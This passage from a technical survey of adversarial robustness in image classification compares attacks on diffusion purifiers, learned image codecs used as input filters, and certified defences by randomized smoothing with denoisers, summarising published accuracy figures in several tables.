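*DiffAttack* (2023) saved memory by computing the gradient one segment of the purifier at a time. It also added a loss that favors perturbations that make the intermediate images deviate from their normal course, which worked best when applied at evenly spaced times in the process. It reported 46.9% robust accuracy for DiffPure at 8/255, almost the same as Lee and Kim's figure. *ADBM* (2024) reduced robust accuracy to 45.8% on a larger classifier, for which the original result was 71.3% and Lee and Kim's was 51.1%.

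### Exact gradients and repeated scoring

*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) removed the need for approximation. Its attack saves only the picture and the random noise at each step, then recomputes the steps one at a time during the backward pass to get each one's gradient. Memory use no longer grows with the number of steps, but the running time roughly doubles.

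Du and colleagues also changed how to count successes. Because DiffPure is random, they warn against counting an attack as successful the first time the system mislabels the image during the attack. Suppose the system labels an image correctly on 99% of runs. If the attacker checks it once after each of 100 steps, the chance of seeing at least one wrong label is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Du and colleagues therefore saved the finished images, ran each through the purifier 50 times and averaged the predictions. When they scored *DiffAttack* this way, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 61.6% instead of the reported 46.9%.

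Single runs also give noisy estimates. In three trials on the same 60 images, robust accuracy ranged from 48.3% to 58.3% with one run per image, and from 55.0% to 58.3% with 50 runs per image.

The table compares the evaluations for the same types of classifier:

| Evaluation of DiffPure | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 0.5 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, static attack | 89.6% | 90.4% | 67.0% |
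| Nie and colleagues, adjoint gradients | 70.6% | 78.6% | 40.9% |
| Lee and Kim, shortened purifier | 46.8% | 79.5% | 38.7% |
| Du and colleagues, exact gradients, one run | 43.5% | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Du and colleagues, exact gradients, 50 runs | 41.8% | 77.7% | 22.0% |

The last row describes a defence that needs 50 times as much computation. A filter in ordinary use would probably process each image once, so the row above is the better guide. If the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one success, even that row overstates how well the defence works.

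The better attacks achieved much less at the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Perturbations within this budget are less than a third as long as a full 8/255 perturbation, and DiffPure's noise masks them better. Averaging 50 runs also recovers 7.7 points at this budget, presumably because many images are close to the boundary and fail only on some draws. Averaging does not help at 8/255, so most of the successful attacks there must work on the majority of draws.

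The ImageNet result comes from only 100 images, so its standard error is about four percentage points, but the drop from 40.9% is far larger. Lee and Kim's ImageNet attack used 20 PGD steps, compared with 50 in the later test, which may explain why it was much less successful.

Exact gradients also change the explanation for DiffPure's early success. Nie and colleagues tested a version whose reverse process adds no fresh noise. Its robust accuracy was 39.9%, compared with 70.6% for the standard version, and they suggested that randomness protected the defence. Under attacks with exact gradients, the standard version scores 42–44% at the same budget, so most of the 31-point gap apparently came from the difficulty of attacking the random version rather than from real robustness.

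Du and colleagues found that robust accuracy had been overestimated even more for an older purifier, which takes 1,500 small random steps towards more probable pictures. Its robust accuracy was 54.9% in the original BPDA test. When they tested a version with smooth gradients, it scored 49.8% under BPDA and 6.1% under exact gradients.

They also tested a diffusion purifier trained on photographs of food instead of CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-10, it kept 82.8% clean accuracy but only 7.7% robust accuracy at 8/255. The same type of purifier trained on CIFAR-10 scored 90.8% and 35.5%, respectively.

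### Newer purifiers at three budgets

Wang and colleagues, whose transferred attacks also defeated the mean and Gaussian filters described earlier, tested five diffusion purifiers in the same way on ImageNet photographs, computing each attack through a fast purifier with three denoising steps. The table gives untargeted success rates, with plain PGD on the bare classifier in the first column:

| Purifier | Static PGD, 4/255 | BPDA and EOT, 4/255 | PGD and EOT, 4/255 | PGD and EOT, 8/255 | PGD and EOT, 16/255 |
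|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure (2022) | 6.0% | 15.8% | 63.6% | 97.8% | 100% |
| MimicDiffusion (2024) | 24.8% | 48.6% | 80.8% | 97.4% | 100% |
| ContrastDiff (2024) | 5.0% | 15.8% | 58.0% | 97.0% | 100% |
| DCDefense (2025) | 6.0% | 22.6% | 69.6% | 98.2% | 100% |
| SSNI (2025) | 6.2% | 64.0% | 91.2% | 99.6% | 100% |

At 4/255, attacks succeeded on more than half the photographs for every purifier, so the median perturbation needed was no larger than that. At 8/255, they succeeded on almost all of them. Based on the static column alone, four of the five purifiers would have appeared to stop nearly all attacks at 4/255.

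SSNI, which sets the noise level separately for each image, was the easiest to defeat with an adaptive attack. None of the three newer alternatives to it did much better than DiffPure, and two did worse.

Wang and colleagues tested several specialised attacks using the same fast purifier. DiffHammer (2024) replaces EOT's average over draws with a loss modelled on expectation–maximisation, a statistical method for data with hidden groupings. DiffBreak (2025) limits the perturbation by a learned measure of visible difference instead of its ℓ∞ size. Against DiffPure, PGD with EOT succeeded on 63.6% of images, more than DiffAttack (60.0%), DiffBreak (53.0%) or DiffHammer (47.2%).

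This does not show how the attacks would rank with direct access to DiffPure. All of them had to transfer from another purifier, and DiffBreak had a different kind of limit, which Wang and colleagues set to match the visible difference their own attack produced.

The number of random draws mattered more than the accuracy of the substitute purifier. With one draw per step, PGD succeeded against DiffPure on 49.0% of images, compared with 63.6% for five draws and 67.4% for ten. Increasing the substitute's denoising steps from three to five raised success only from 63.6% to 64.0%. An evaluation that uses a single draw to save time can therefore overstate robustness even if its gradients are good.

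### What purification leaves behind

A purifier's name suggests that it subtracts the perturbation and returns the original picture. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding random changes of +16/255 or −16/255 to every colour value and comparing the purifier's output before and after. They repeated this with five sets of changes and averaged ten runs of each random purifier. They then sorted the colour values into three groups:

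- Purified: the output never moved by more than 2/255.
- Smoothed: the output always moved by more than 2/255 and always in the same direction, although the input had moved both ways.
- Sensitive: everything else. Here the output still depended on the change, so an attacker could use it.

Many values fell into the smoothed group and fewer into the purified one. Wang and colleagues conclude that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation. They usually weaken or redirect it, producing an image that differs from the clean original. An adaptive attack can then shape the perturbation so that what remains after purification still misleads the classifier. In their examples, DiffPure visibly altered the attacked images without removing the attack's effect.

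The measurement probably exaggerates the size of the smoothed group for random purifiers. All five comparisons use the same baseline, which is an average of only ten random runs. If that average is too low, all five outputs will seem to have moved up. When the purifier's randomness is large compared with 2/255, chance alone can put up to about 31% of values in the smoothed group. The test also used random changes instead of adversarial ones. The success of the adaptive attacks is stronger evidence that purifiers leave usable perturbations behind.

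The same behaviour explains why BPDA fails when it replaces the purifier with the identity function. As *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes, BPDA assumes that purification brings attacked images close to clean ones. Wang and colleagues found that JPEG and simple smoothing filters leave clean images nearly unchanged, but diffusion purifiers alter their structure.

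In the simplified calculation above, the purifier keeps between 8% and 90% of a change at t* = 0.1, depending on the pattern. BPDA uses the identity function, which keeps 100% of every pattern, so the attack uses much of its budget on changes that the purifier will remove.

In Du and colleagues' tests at 8/255, BPDA with 20 draws left DiffPure at 86.1% accuracy, while exact gradients reduced it to 41.8%. Before DiffPure, researchers regarded BPDA with EOT as the strongest test for purifiers of this kind, and many older robustness figures therefore depend on it.

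### Defences with more noise

Lee and Kim responded to their own attack with a purifier that cleans each image eight times, lightly at first and then more strongly, and averages ten such runs. It scored 55.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 42.2% on ImageNet at 4/255 under PGD with EOT. They computed the attack's gradients through a much shorter version of the purifier, with three cleaning passes, so exact gradients might lower both figures. Nguyen and colleagues timed the defence at 47 seconds per image on ImageNet.

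Nguyen and colleagues' own defence, NADD, uses much more noise than earlier purifiers and corrects the picture during denoising to keep it from drifting into another class. The correction steers the picture towards a ring around the attacked input, close enough to stay recognisable but outside the immediate surroundings, which the classifier is likely to mislabel. NADD also adds extra noise during the reverse process. It needs only 29 steps on ImageNet and takes 1.08 seconds per image.

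Nguyen and colleagues report 44.2% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, two points above the previous best. The defence takes few steps, so it is practical to backpropagate through all of it, which removes one common source of error. But AutoAttack was much weaker than PGD with EOT against DiffPure, and NADD adds even more randomness. GDMP is another reason for caution, because it also kept its output near the input, which helped the attacker. The ring's inner edge addresses this problem, but an attacker who knows where the ring lies can aim for images inside it that the classifier mislabels.

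### Comparison with adversarial training

Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public benchmark that scores defences with AutoAttack. They ran both the standard version of AutoAttack and the version for randomised defences, because the standard one lowered DiffPure's accuracy more in a few cases, and they reported the lower result. DiffPure beat the best comparable models by 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and by 3.0 points on ImageNet with the same type of classifier.

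The exact-gradient results reverse that ranking. The table sets them beside the strongest adversarially trained models of the same type in Nie and colleagues' and Lee and Kim's comparisons. The adversarially trained models have no randomness, so AutoAttack suits them better than it suits DiffPure:

| Test | DiffPure, one run: clean, robust | Adversarially trained: clean, robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 88.8%, 43.5% | 87.5%, 63.4% |
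| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 0.5 | 90.8%, 70.0% | 91.8%, 78.8% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 75.0%, 24.0% | 64.0%, 37.9% |

The figures come from different samples of images, but the gaps in robust accuracy are too large for that to explain all of them. DiffPure keeps 11 points more clean accuracy on ImageNet. The adversarially trained models all date from 2022 or earlier, so the comparison may understate the present gap.

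Purification may still have an advantage against attacks the defender did not expect. A CIFAR-10 model trained on ℓ∞ attacks scored 49.0% at 8/255, but only 19.2% at an ℓ2 budget of 1 and 4.8% against an attack that slightly warps the picture. DiffPure, with the same type of classifier, scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0%. The DiffPure figures rely on adjoint gradients and are probably too high. At 8/255, DiffPure's original score fell by 27 points under an attack using exact gradients. A similar loss on the other two tests would still leave it well ahead of the adversarially trained model.

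## Learned image compression

Learned image codecs are neural networks that compress pictures. Like diffusion purifiers, some replace lost detail with plausible new detail, but they are far faster. Räber and colleagues report that one such codec, CRDR, processes 100 images in 1.5 seconds, while Lee and Kim's diffusion defence takes over an hour. That speed makes it practical to attack thousands of images instead of dozens. Their paper *Keep It Real* tests attacks on six codecs used as input filters and concludes that codecs producing realistic pictures are harder to attack.

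### Distortion and realism

JPEG applies the same cosine transform to every picture. A learned codec, as Lu, Shi and Ma (2026), in *End-to-End Learned Image Coding*, describe it, uses trained networks instead:

1. An encoder turns the image x into a compact array of numbers, y.
2. A quantizer rounds y to discrete values, ŷ.
3. An entropy model estimates how likely each value is, so that common values take fewer bits to store.
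4. A decoder rebuilds an image, x̂, from ŷ.

Training minimises R + λD, where R is the number of bits and D is the distortion, usually the mean squared error between the image x and its reconstruction x̂. An input filter decodes the image immediately, so the detail lost in compression matters but the number of bits doesn't.

Minimising distortion tends to blur images. Suppose a code fits two textures equally well, one with pixel values 90, 110, 90, 110 and the other with 110, 90, 110, 90. The decoder minimises its expected squared error by returning their average, 100 at every pixel, which gives a squared error of 100 per pixel. Returning one of the textures instead would look more natural, but half the time it would be wrong by 20 at every pixel, so the expected squared error would be 200 per pixel.

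Realism measures whether decoded pictures, as a group, have the same statistics as real photographs. Developers increase it by training the decoder against a second network, which is trained to tell decoded pictures from originals. *Multi-Realism Image Compression with a Conditional Generator* (Agustsson, Minnen and colleagues, 2022) introduced MRIC, a codec whose decoder has a realism setting, β. In one example, the same 2,345-byte code was decoded at two realism settings. The high-realism version was much sharper, but its mean squared error was about 29% larger. *Controlling Rate, Distortion, and Realism* (Iwai, Miyazaki and Omachi, 2024) introduced CRDR, which adds a setting for the bit rate.

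### Accuracy at three budgets

Räber and colleagues placed each codec in front of ImageNet classifiers and ran untargeted PGD with ℓ∞ budgets of 4, 8 and 16/255. Besides a static attack on the classifier alone, they tried five adaptive attacks:

- Full-gradient PGD backpropagates through the codec and the classifier. For JPEG, it uses Shin and Song's smooth approximation.
- BPDA with the identity computes gradients as if the codec changed nothing.
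- BPDA with a U-Net takes its gradients from an image-to-image network trained to imitate the codec.
- The attack on the codec ignores the classifier and tries to make the codec's output differ as much as possible from its input.
- The adaptive realism attack takes gradients from the same codec at a different β.

The table gives accuracy for ResNet-50. The adaptive columns show the result of the attack that Räber and colleagues selected as most effective:

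| Filter | No attack | Static, 16/255 | Adaptive, 4/255 | Adaptive, 8/255 | Adaptive, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 49.5% | 5.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 7.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HiFiC (realistic) | 61.5% | 51.7% | 11.8% | 6.7% | 1.8% |
| ELIC | 60.0% | 54.7% | 16.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.8% | 49.4% | 26.7% | 12.2% | 2.9% |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.1% | 52.9% | 39.0% | 21.1% | 6.4% |
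| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 41.4% | 16.3% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 52.7% | 34.5% | 21.2% | 8.0% |

Every filter kept more accuracy under a static attack at 16/255 than under an adaptive attack at 4/255. Static testing alone would also have hidden the effect of realism on MRIC, whose two versions differ by only 3.5 points under the static attack.

The figures for MRIC may overstate its robustness, because Räber and colleagues could not run the BPDA attacks or the attack on the codec against it. For low-realism CRDR at 16/255, the 4.1% comes from full-gradient PGD, and the U-Net attack lowered it to 3.0%.

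No attack was best against every codec, as these results at 8/255 show:

| Filter | Full-gradient PGD | BPDA, identity | BPDA, U-Net | Attack on the codec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 5.2% | 10.0% | 0.2% | 64.8% |
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 3.2% | 0.02% | 78.7% |
| HiFiC | 6.7% | 32.2% | 8.0% | 55.4% |
| ELIC | 9.0% | 27.2% | 5.0% | 51.6% |
| CRDR, low realism | 8.6% | 33.6% | 12.1% | 37.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 23.9% | 50.8% | 26.6% | 49.4% |

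The identity works well for Hyperprior and JPEG, which change clean images little, but badly for high-realism CRDR, which, like diffusion purifiers, redraws texture.

### Checking for gradient masking

Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking. Full-gradient PGD had no effect on it, although other attacks reduced its accuracy almost to zero. Its real gradients were no more useful to the attacker than noise. When Räber and colleagues replaced them with random noise and ran 400 steps at 8/255, accuracy was 78.7%, compared with 79.2% for the real gradients.

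They argue that CRDR's advantage at high realism has a different cause. One piece of evidence is that the standard deviation of the loss around attacked images was 0.33 at low realism and 0.32 at high realism, so realism did not make the loss surface rougher. However, both surfaces were about six times as rough as the bare classifier's, so CRDR probably masks its gradients to some extent at either setting.

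They also take CRDR's failure at large perturbation budgets as a sign that its gradients carry useful information, though weak attacks also succeed more often with larger budgets.

The adaptive realism attack suggests that realism adds a little gradient masking. Against high-realism CRDR (β = 5.12) at 8/255, attacking with the codec's own gradients reduced accuracy to 24.3%, while using gradients from β = 0.64 reduced it to 21.2%. Lowering β further to 0 weakened the attack, leaving accuracy at 28.8%. Against low-realism CRDR, no borrowed gradients worked better than the codec's own.

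At 16/255, the U-Net attack left high-realism CRDR with 8.0% accuracy, and full-gradient PGD left 13.9%. Räber and colleagues interpret this as a sign that masking increases at large budgets, but they ran the U-Net attack for 100 steps and full-gradient PGD for only 10. In a separate test with 100 steps, full-gradient PGD left just 2.5%, so the true gradients were more effective than the U-Net's. This supports the claim that CRDR's robustness is mostly not masking, but it also shows that the attack used for the main results stopped too early.

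### More attack steps

Räber and colleagues reran full-gradient PGD on 5,000 images with up to 400 steps, which takes 40 times as much computation per image as the default of 10. Each cell gives CRDR's accuracy at low realism, then at high realism:

| PGD steps | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.4%, 46.1% | 16.2%, 36.1% | 8.6%, 24.4% | 3.8%, 13.9% |
| 50 | 20.4%, 38.1% | 9.4%, 23.3% | 3.1%, 10.9% | 0.7%, 4.1% |
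| 100 | 20.1%, 37.1% | 8.2%, 20.8% | 2.4%, 8.9% | 0.4%, 2.5% |
| 400 | 19.6%, 36.9% | 7.7%, 19.2% | 1.5%, 6.5% | 0.3%, 1.3% |

At 8/255, the longer attack cut high-realism accuracy from 24.4% to 6.5%. Results at 2/255 and 4/255 had nearly settled by 400 steps, but accuracy at 8/255 still fell by about one percentage point between steps 200 and 400.

With 400 steps, the advantage of high realism shrinks from 17.3 percentage points at 2/255 to 11.5 at 4/255, 4.9 at 8/255 and 1.0 at 16/255. Some of this is unavoidable because both accuracies are approaching zero. A steadier measure is to compare the budgets that leave similar accuracy. High realism at 4/255 leaves about the same accuracy as low realism at 2/255 (19.2% and 19.6%), and the same is true of high realism at 8/255 and low realism at 4/255, and of 16/255 and 8/255. An attacker can therefore cancel the benefit of realism in CRDR with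 a perturbation slightly less than twice as large.

Even 400 steps may not be enough to find the worst case. The attack used a fixed step size of a quarter of the budget, and Räber and colleagues did not combine the longer runs with gradients computed at lower realism.

### What realism contributes

Räber and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect. Realistic pictures resemble the photographs the classifier was trained on, and the invented detail may obscure the perturbation. The first explanation has more support. Without any attack, raising CRDR's realism increased accuracy from 46.0% to 61.7%, so the classifier does worse on the blurrier pictures. It probably also has smaller margins on the blurry pictures it gets right, which would make them easier to attack.

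In CRDR and MRIC, β affects only the decoder. At a given bit-rate setting, the low- and high-realism versions start from the same code, so the high-realism version cannot have discarded more of the perturbation during encoding. Any advantage it has must come from how the decoder and classifier treat what remains. The decoder is deterministic, so an attacker can work out what detail it will generate. A useful control would be to retrain the classifier on low-realism output and repeat the attacks. If most of the gap between the two versions disappeared, the classifier's greater familiarity with realistic images would explain it.

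Across different codecs, accuracy under attack does not consistently rise with realism. HiFiC is realistic but kept only 11.8% accuracy at 4/255, less than ELIC and much less than low-realism MRIC. Hyperprior did far worse than HiFiC, but its high clean accuracy and poor static results suggest that it also removed much less detail. The gain from realism also depends on the classifier. With a vision transformer at 16/255, CRDR kept 2.2% accuracy at low realism and 2.5% at high realism.

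Räber and colleagues also placed high-realism CRDR before eleven adversarially trained ImageNet models, and it lowered the accuracy of every one. At 8/255, the range fell from 38.8–51.1% to 32.6–46.0%. The codec may remove features that these models rely on, or the models may be too closely fitted to the kind of noise that PGD produces. In either case, a filter that restored attacked images to their clean originals should have improved accuracy.

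Räber and colleagues suggest that perfect realism would be an ideal defence, because it would move every input back among natural images and eliminate the perturbation. But realism does not require the output to match the input, so a decoder that ignored its input and returned a random photograph would be perfectly realistic but useless as a defence. *DiffBreak* makes a related objection to diffusion purifiers, arguing that gradient attacks steer the diffusion model itself, so that the model's outputs follow an adversarial distribution instead of the natural one.

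*Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression* (2026) reports that diffusion codecs come close to perfect realism, which would make them the natural test. Räber and colleagues left them out because of the computation required, but attacked a shortened version of Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier at 8/255. The attack took two days on two high-end graphics processors for 64 images. After allowing for errors on clean images, they estimated the purifier's accuracy under attack at 19.9%. CRDR kept 8.9% with the same number of PGD steps, but the diffusion test was small and used a random target.

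### Repeated compression

*Keep It Real* also corrects a claim in the group's earlier paper, *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*. There, Räber and colleagues tested JPEG, ELIC and HiFiC on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. These are ResNet-50's accuracies under ten-step iterated FGSM:

| Filter | Static, 8/255 | Full gradient, 4/255 | Full gradient, 8/255 | Full gradient, 12/255 |
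|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 98.5% | 29.0% | 21.0% | 16.8% |
| ELIC | 98.1% | 53.8% | 29.3% | 17.8% |
| HiFiC | 96.2% | 37.9% | 20.1% | 12.5% |

One round of compression gave limited protection against the full-gradient attack, but several rounds seemed to give much more. After five rounds of JPEG, accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 was above 90%, even though the attack backpropagated through all five rounds.

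The later paper repeated the test on ImageNet, with 50 rounds of JPEG in the defence and a varying number in the attack's gradient calculation:

| Rounds modelled by the attack | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 67.9% |
| 25 | 65.7% |
| 10 | 58.8% |
| 5 | 43.6% |
| 1 | 7.1% |

Modelling the defence less faithfully made the attack far stronger, probably because of Shin and Song's approximation. One round of JPEG moves the coefficients to multiples of their step sizes, where the approximation has almost no slope. Later rounds then change the picture very little but block most of the gradient. An attacker who models a single round avoids this problem. The effect was milder with CRDR, where the best attack against several rounds modelled fewer rounds than the defence used.

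### Attacks on other learned codecs

Sui, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Learned Image Compression-Resistant Adversarial Perturbations*, studied an attacker who does not know a codec's quality level. They used CIFAR-10 and a codec with six levels, from the strongest compression (level 1) to the weakest (level 6). At 4/255, a PGD attack computed for level 2 reduced accuracy to 37.9% at that level but left it at 85.7% at level 6. As with JPEG, an attack computed for more than one level transferred better. An attack computed for two well-chosen levels reduced average accuracy across all six to 46.8% at 4/255, 36.1% at 8/255 and 30.4% at 16/255.

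An attacker can also make a codec output a different picture. In *Control Your View*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this with four learned codecs and photographs of 768×512 pixels. For most inputs, a codec's output is close to its input, so following the gradient only blends in the target picture until the perturbation reaches its size limit. To get further, the attack must find the rare inputs at which the codec amplifies small changes. It needs large steps to reach them and small steps to stay there, so PGD with a fixed step size failed. The attack succeeded when the step size was halved after each fifth of the run.

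At a budget of 0.10 (about 26/255), the decoded images typically differed from the target by 18 to 31 colour levels per value, depending on the codec. The longest runs took between 1,500 and 40,000 steps. The attacked images also needed far more bits. With the LALIC codec, the average rose from 0.11 to 2.6 bits per pixel at a budget of 0.08. A filter could use this increase to detect attacks, although an attacker who knew about the check could try to keep the code short.

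Replacing a whole picture is much harder than changing a label, so these budgets do not show the budget a classifier attack needs. However, they show that Räber and colleagues' attack on the codec, which used 20 steps of a fixed size, is a weak test of how much an attack can change a codec's output.

Even against attackers who ignore the filter, learned codecs do not always remove perturbations better than older codecs. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) compared codecs that shrink face pictures to between 512 and 1,024 bytes, using three attacks computed without access to the face-recognition system. JPEG 2000 removed the perturbations best in almost every test. At 512 bytes and perturbation budgets of 0.06 (about 15/255) or more, the study's own trained codecs performed worst. Codecs designed to preserve a person's identity may also preserve perturbations that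 interfere with recognition.

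## Randomized smoothing with a denoiser

For almost every filter described so far, the measured robust accuracy is an upper limit that a better attack could lower. Randomized smoothing instead gives a lower limit, and it works on full-sized photographs. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes a majority vote. A theorem gives a distance within which no perturbation can change the result.

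### The theorem

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of x:

g(x) = the label c with the largest P(f(x + z) = c), where z ~ N(0, σ²I)

Each colour value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose f gives the winning label to at least a share p_A of the noisy copies, and any other label to at most p_B. Then g keeps the same label for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

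R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. In practice, Cohen and colleagues assume that one rival label gets all the remaining votes. Writing p for p_A, this simplifies the certified radius to

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The proof asks how far the winner's share can fall when a perturbation δ moves the centre of the noisy copies from x to x + δ. The two clouds of copies overlap, so a label that wins easily in the first must keep a good share of the second. A result from statistical testing, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies the worst case: a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. It gives the winning label to a share p of the original copies, namely those that lie least far in the direction of the shift. For that classifier, the winner's share after the shift is

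Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier with the same p does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone cannot justify a larger radius, because for any longer perturbation there is a classifier with the same vote shares whose label changes.

Suppose σ = 0.5, or about 128 colour steps, and f labels at least 90% of the noisy copies "dog". The certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. A perturbation of length 0.5 could cut the share for "dog" to 61%, which is still a majority.

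On a 32×32 colour image, a radius of 0.64 covers an ℓ∞ budget of 0.64/55.4 = 0.0116, or about 2.9/255. The usual test budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with a length of up to 1.74. To cover that length with the same σ, f would have to label about 99.97% of the noisy copies "dog".

### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the most likely class, then 100,000 new copies to calculate a lower bound on p, that class's share, with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is one half or lower, the system abstains.

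Even a unanimous vote does not prove that p is 1, so the number of copies limits the radius. At 99.9% confidence, the limits are:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on p | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 3.81σ |

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the system labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues measured it on 500 ImageNet pictures, using a ResNet-50 that they had trained on noisy images:

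| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros come from the limit on the radius, which is 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 1.9 at σ = 0.5. More noise raises this limit but hides more of the image, so accuracy on unperturbed images falls from 67% to 44%.

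DiffPure, the diffusion purifier, also starts by adding Gaussian noise, so the theorem would apply if DiffPure took a majority vote over many runs. Its setting for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 corresponds to a σ of about 0.17. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 runs would certify a radius of 0.65, far short of the 1.74 that the attacks could use.

### Adding a denoiser

Ordinary classifiers perform poorly with this much noise. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports that smoothing a standard ResNet-50 gave a certified accuracy of 4% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. Placing a trained denoiser D in front of it, so that the base classifier became f(D(x + z)), raised certified accuracy to 33%. A ResNet-50 trained on noisy images reached 52%.

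Salman and colleagues' denoiser only has to remove noise that the defender added from a known distribution, whereas the guided denoiser that Athalye and Carlini broke had to remove whatever perturbation an attacker chose. The smoothing theorem treats the denoiser and classifier as a single function and holds for any function, so a bad denoiser shrinks the certified radius but cannot invalidate it.

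Salman and colleagues increased certified accuracy by training the denoiser to preserve the classifier's label as well as the picture, though this left strange artefacts in the images. The denoiser also worked with classifiers it had not been trained on, reaching 31% in the ResNet-50 test. The researchers used it to certify predictions from four commercial image-recognition services, including Google's and Amazon's. To save money, they sent only 100 noisy copies per picture at σ = 0.25, which would limit the certified radius to about 0.38 at 99.9% confidence.

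Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a public diffusion model. For each noisy copy, their method does the following:

1. Find the time t at which the diffusion model expects this much noise, from σ² = (1 − αₜ)/αₜ.
2. Multiply the noisy copy by √αₜ to match the pictures the model saw in training.
3. Run the denoising network once to estimate the clean picture.
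4. Classify the estimate with an ordinary classifier.

The formula applies on the diffusion model's colour scale, from −1 to 1, so the radius has to be halved for the 0–1 scale.

Running the denoiser once gives a blurry picture. The full multi-step process gives a sharper one, but it adds new noise at each step and may introduce details that belong to a different class. Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers did better on the blurry version. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) likewise reports that extra denoising steps make the predictions more variable.

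A multi-step method without fresh noise did better still, raising one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8% at σ = 1 on CIFAR-10. But it ran the diffusion model 35 times per noisy copy, which takes a lot of compute when certification requires 100,000 copies.

Diffusion models also seem to benefit from training on many noise levels. At σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly labeled 72.3% of CIFAR-10 images cleaned by a standard diffusion model, compared with 60.1% when the model had trained on that noise level alone.

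### Certified accuracy up to 2026

Denoising errors still reduce accuracy. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) search for noise that the diffusion model removes badly, much as PGD searches for a perturbation. They then train the classifier on the resulting images. They report the best certified accuracy to date at most of the radii they tested on ImageNet and at the larger radii on CIFAR-10.

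The table gives each method's best result at each radius, with the ℓ∞ budget that the radius covers. Salman and colleagues' figures are for a denoiser trained with access to the classifier, and Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures are for the better of two classifiers fine-tuned on denoised images:

| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ budget covered | Cohen and colleagues | Salman and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
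|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 0.3/255 | 49% | 33% | 71.1% | 74% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 0.7/255 | 37% | 14% | 54.3% | 64% |
| ImageNet, 1.5 | 1.0/255 | 29% | 6% | 38.1% | 56% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 1.3/255 | 19% | – | 29.5% | 40% |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 2.0/255 | 12% | – | 13.1% | 29% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 1.2/255 | 61% | 56% | 79.3% | 69.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 43% | 41% | 65.5% | 62.8% |
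| CIFAR-10, 0.75 | 3.5/255 | 32% | 28% | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 22% | 19% | 36.4% | 46.6% |

The classifiers differ, so the columns do not isolate the effect of each method. Hedayatnia and colleagues also ran Carlini and colleagues' method, with fine-tuning, on their own classifiers. Their training added 1 to 7 points over that baseline on ImageNet and 0 to 6 on CIFAR-10. Their ImageNet figures come from only 100 images, with a standard error of four to five points.

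Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) found in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that the noise level σ giving the largest certified radius differs widely between images, so they use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ for each image. They certify this choice too, because an attacker might try to change it, and the final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. At radii from 0.5 to 1.0 on CIFAR-10, the method improved certified accuracy by 16–20% in relative terms over earlier methods that varied σ. It required about 60% more computation.

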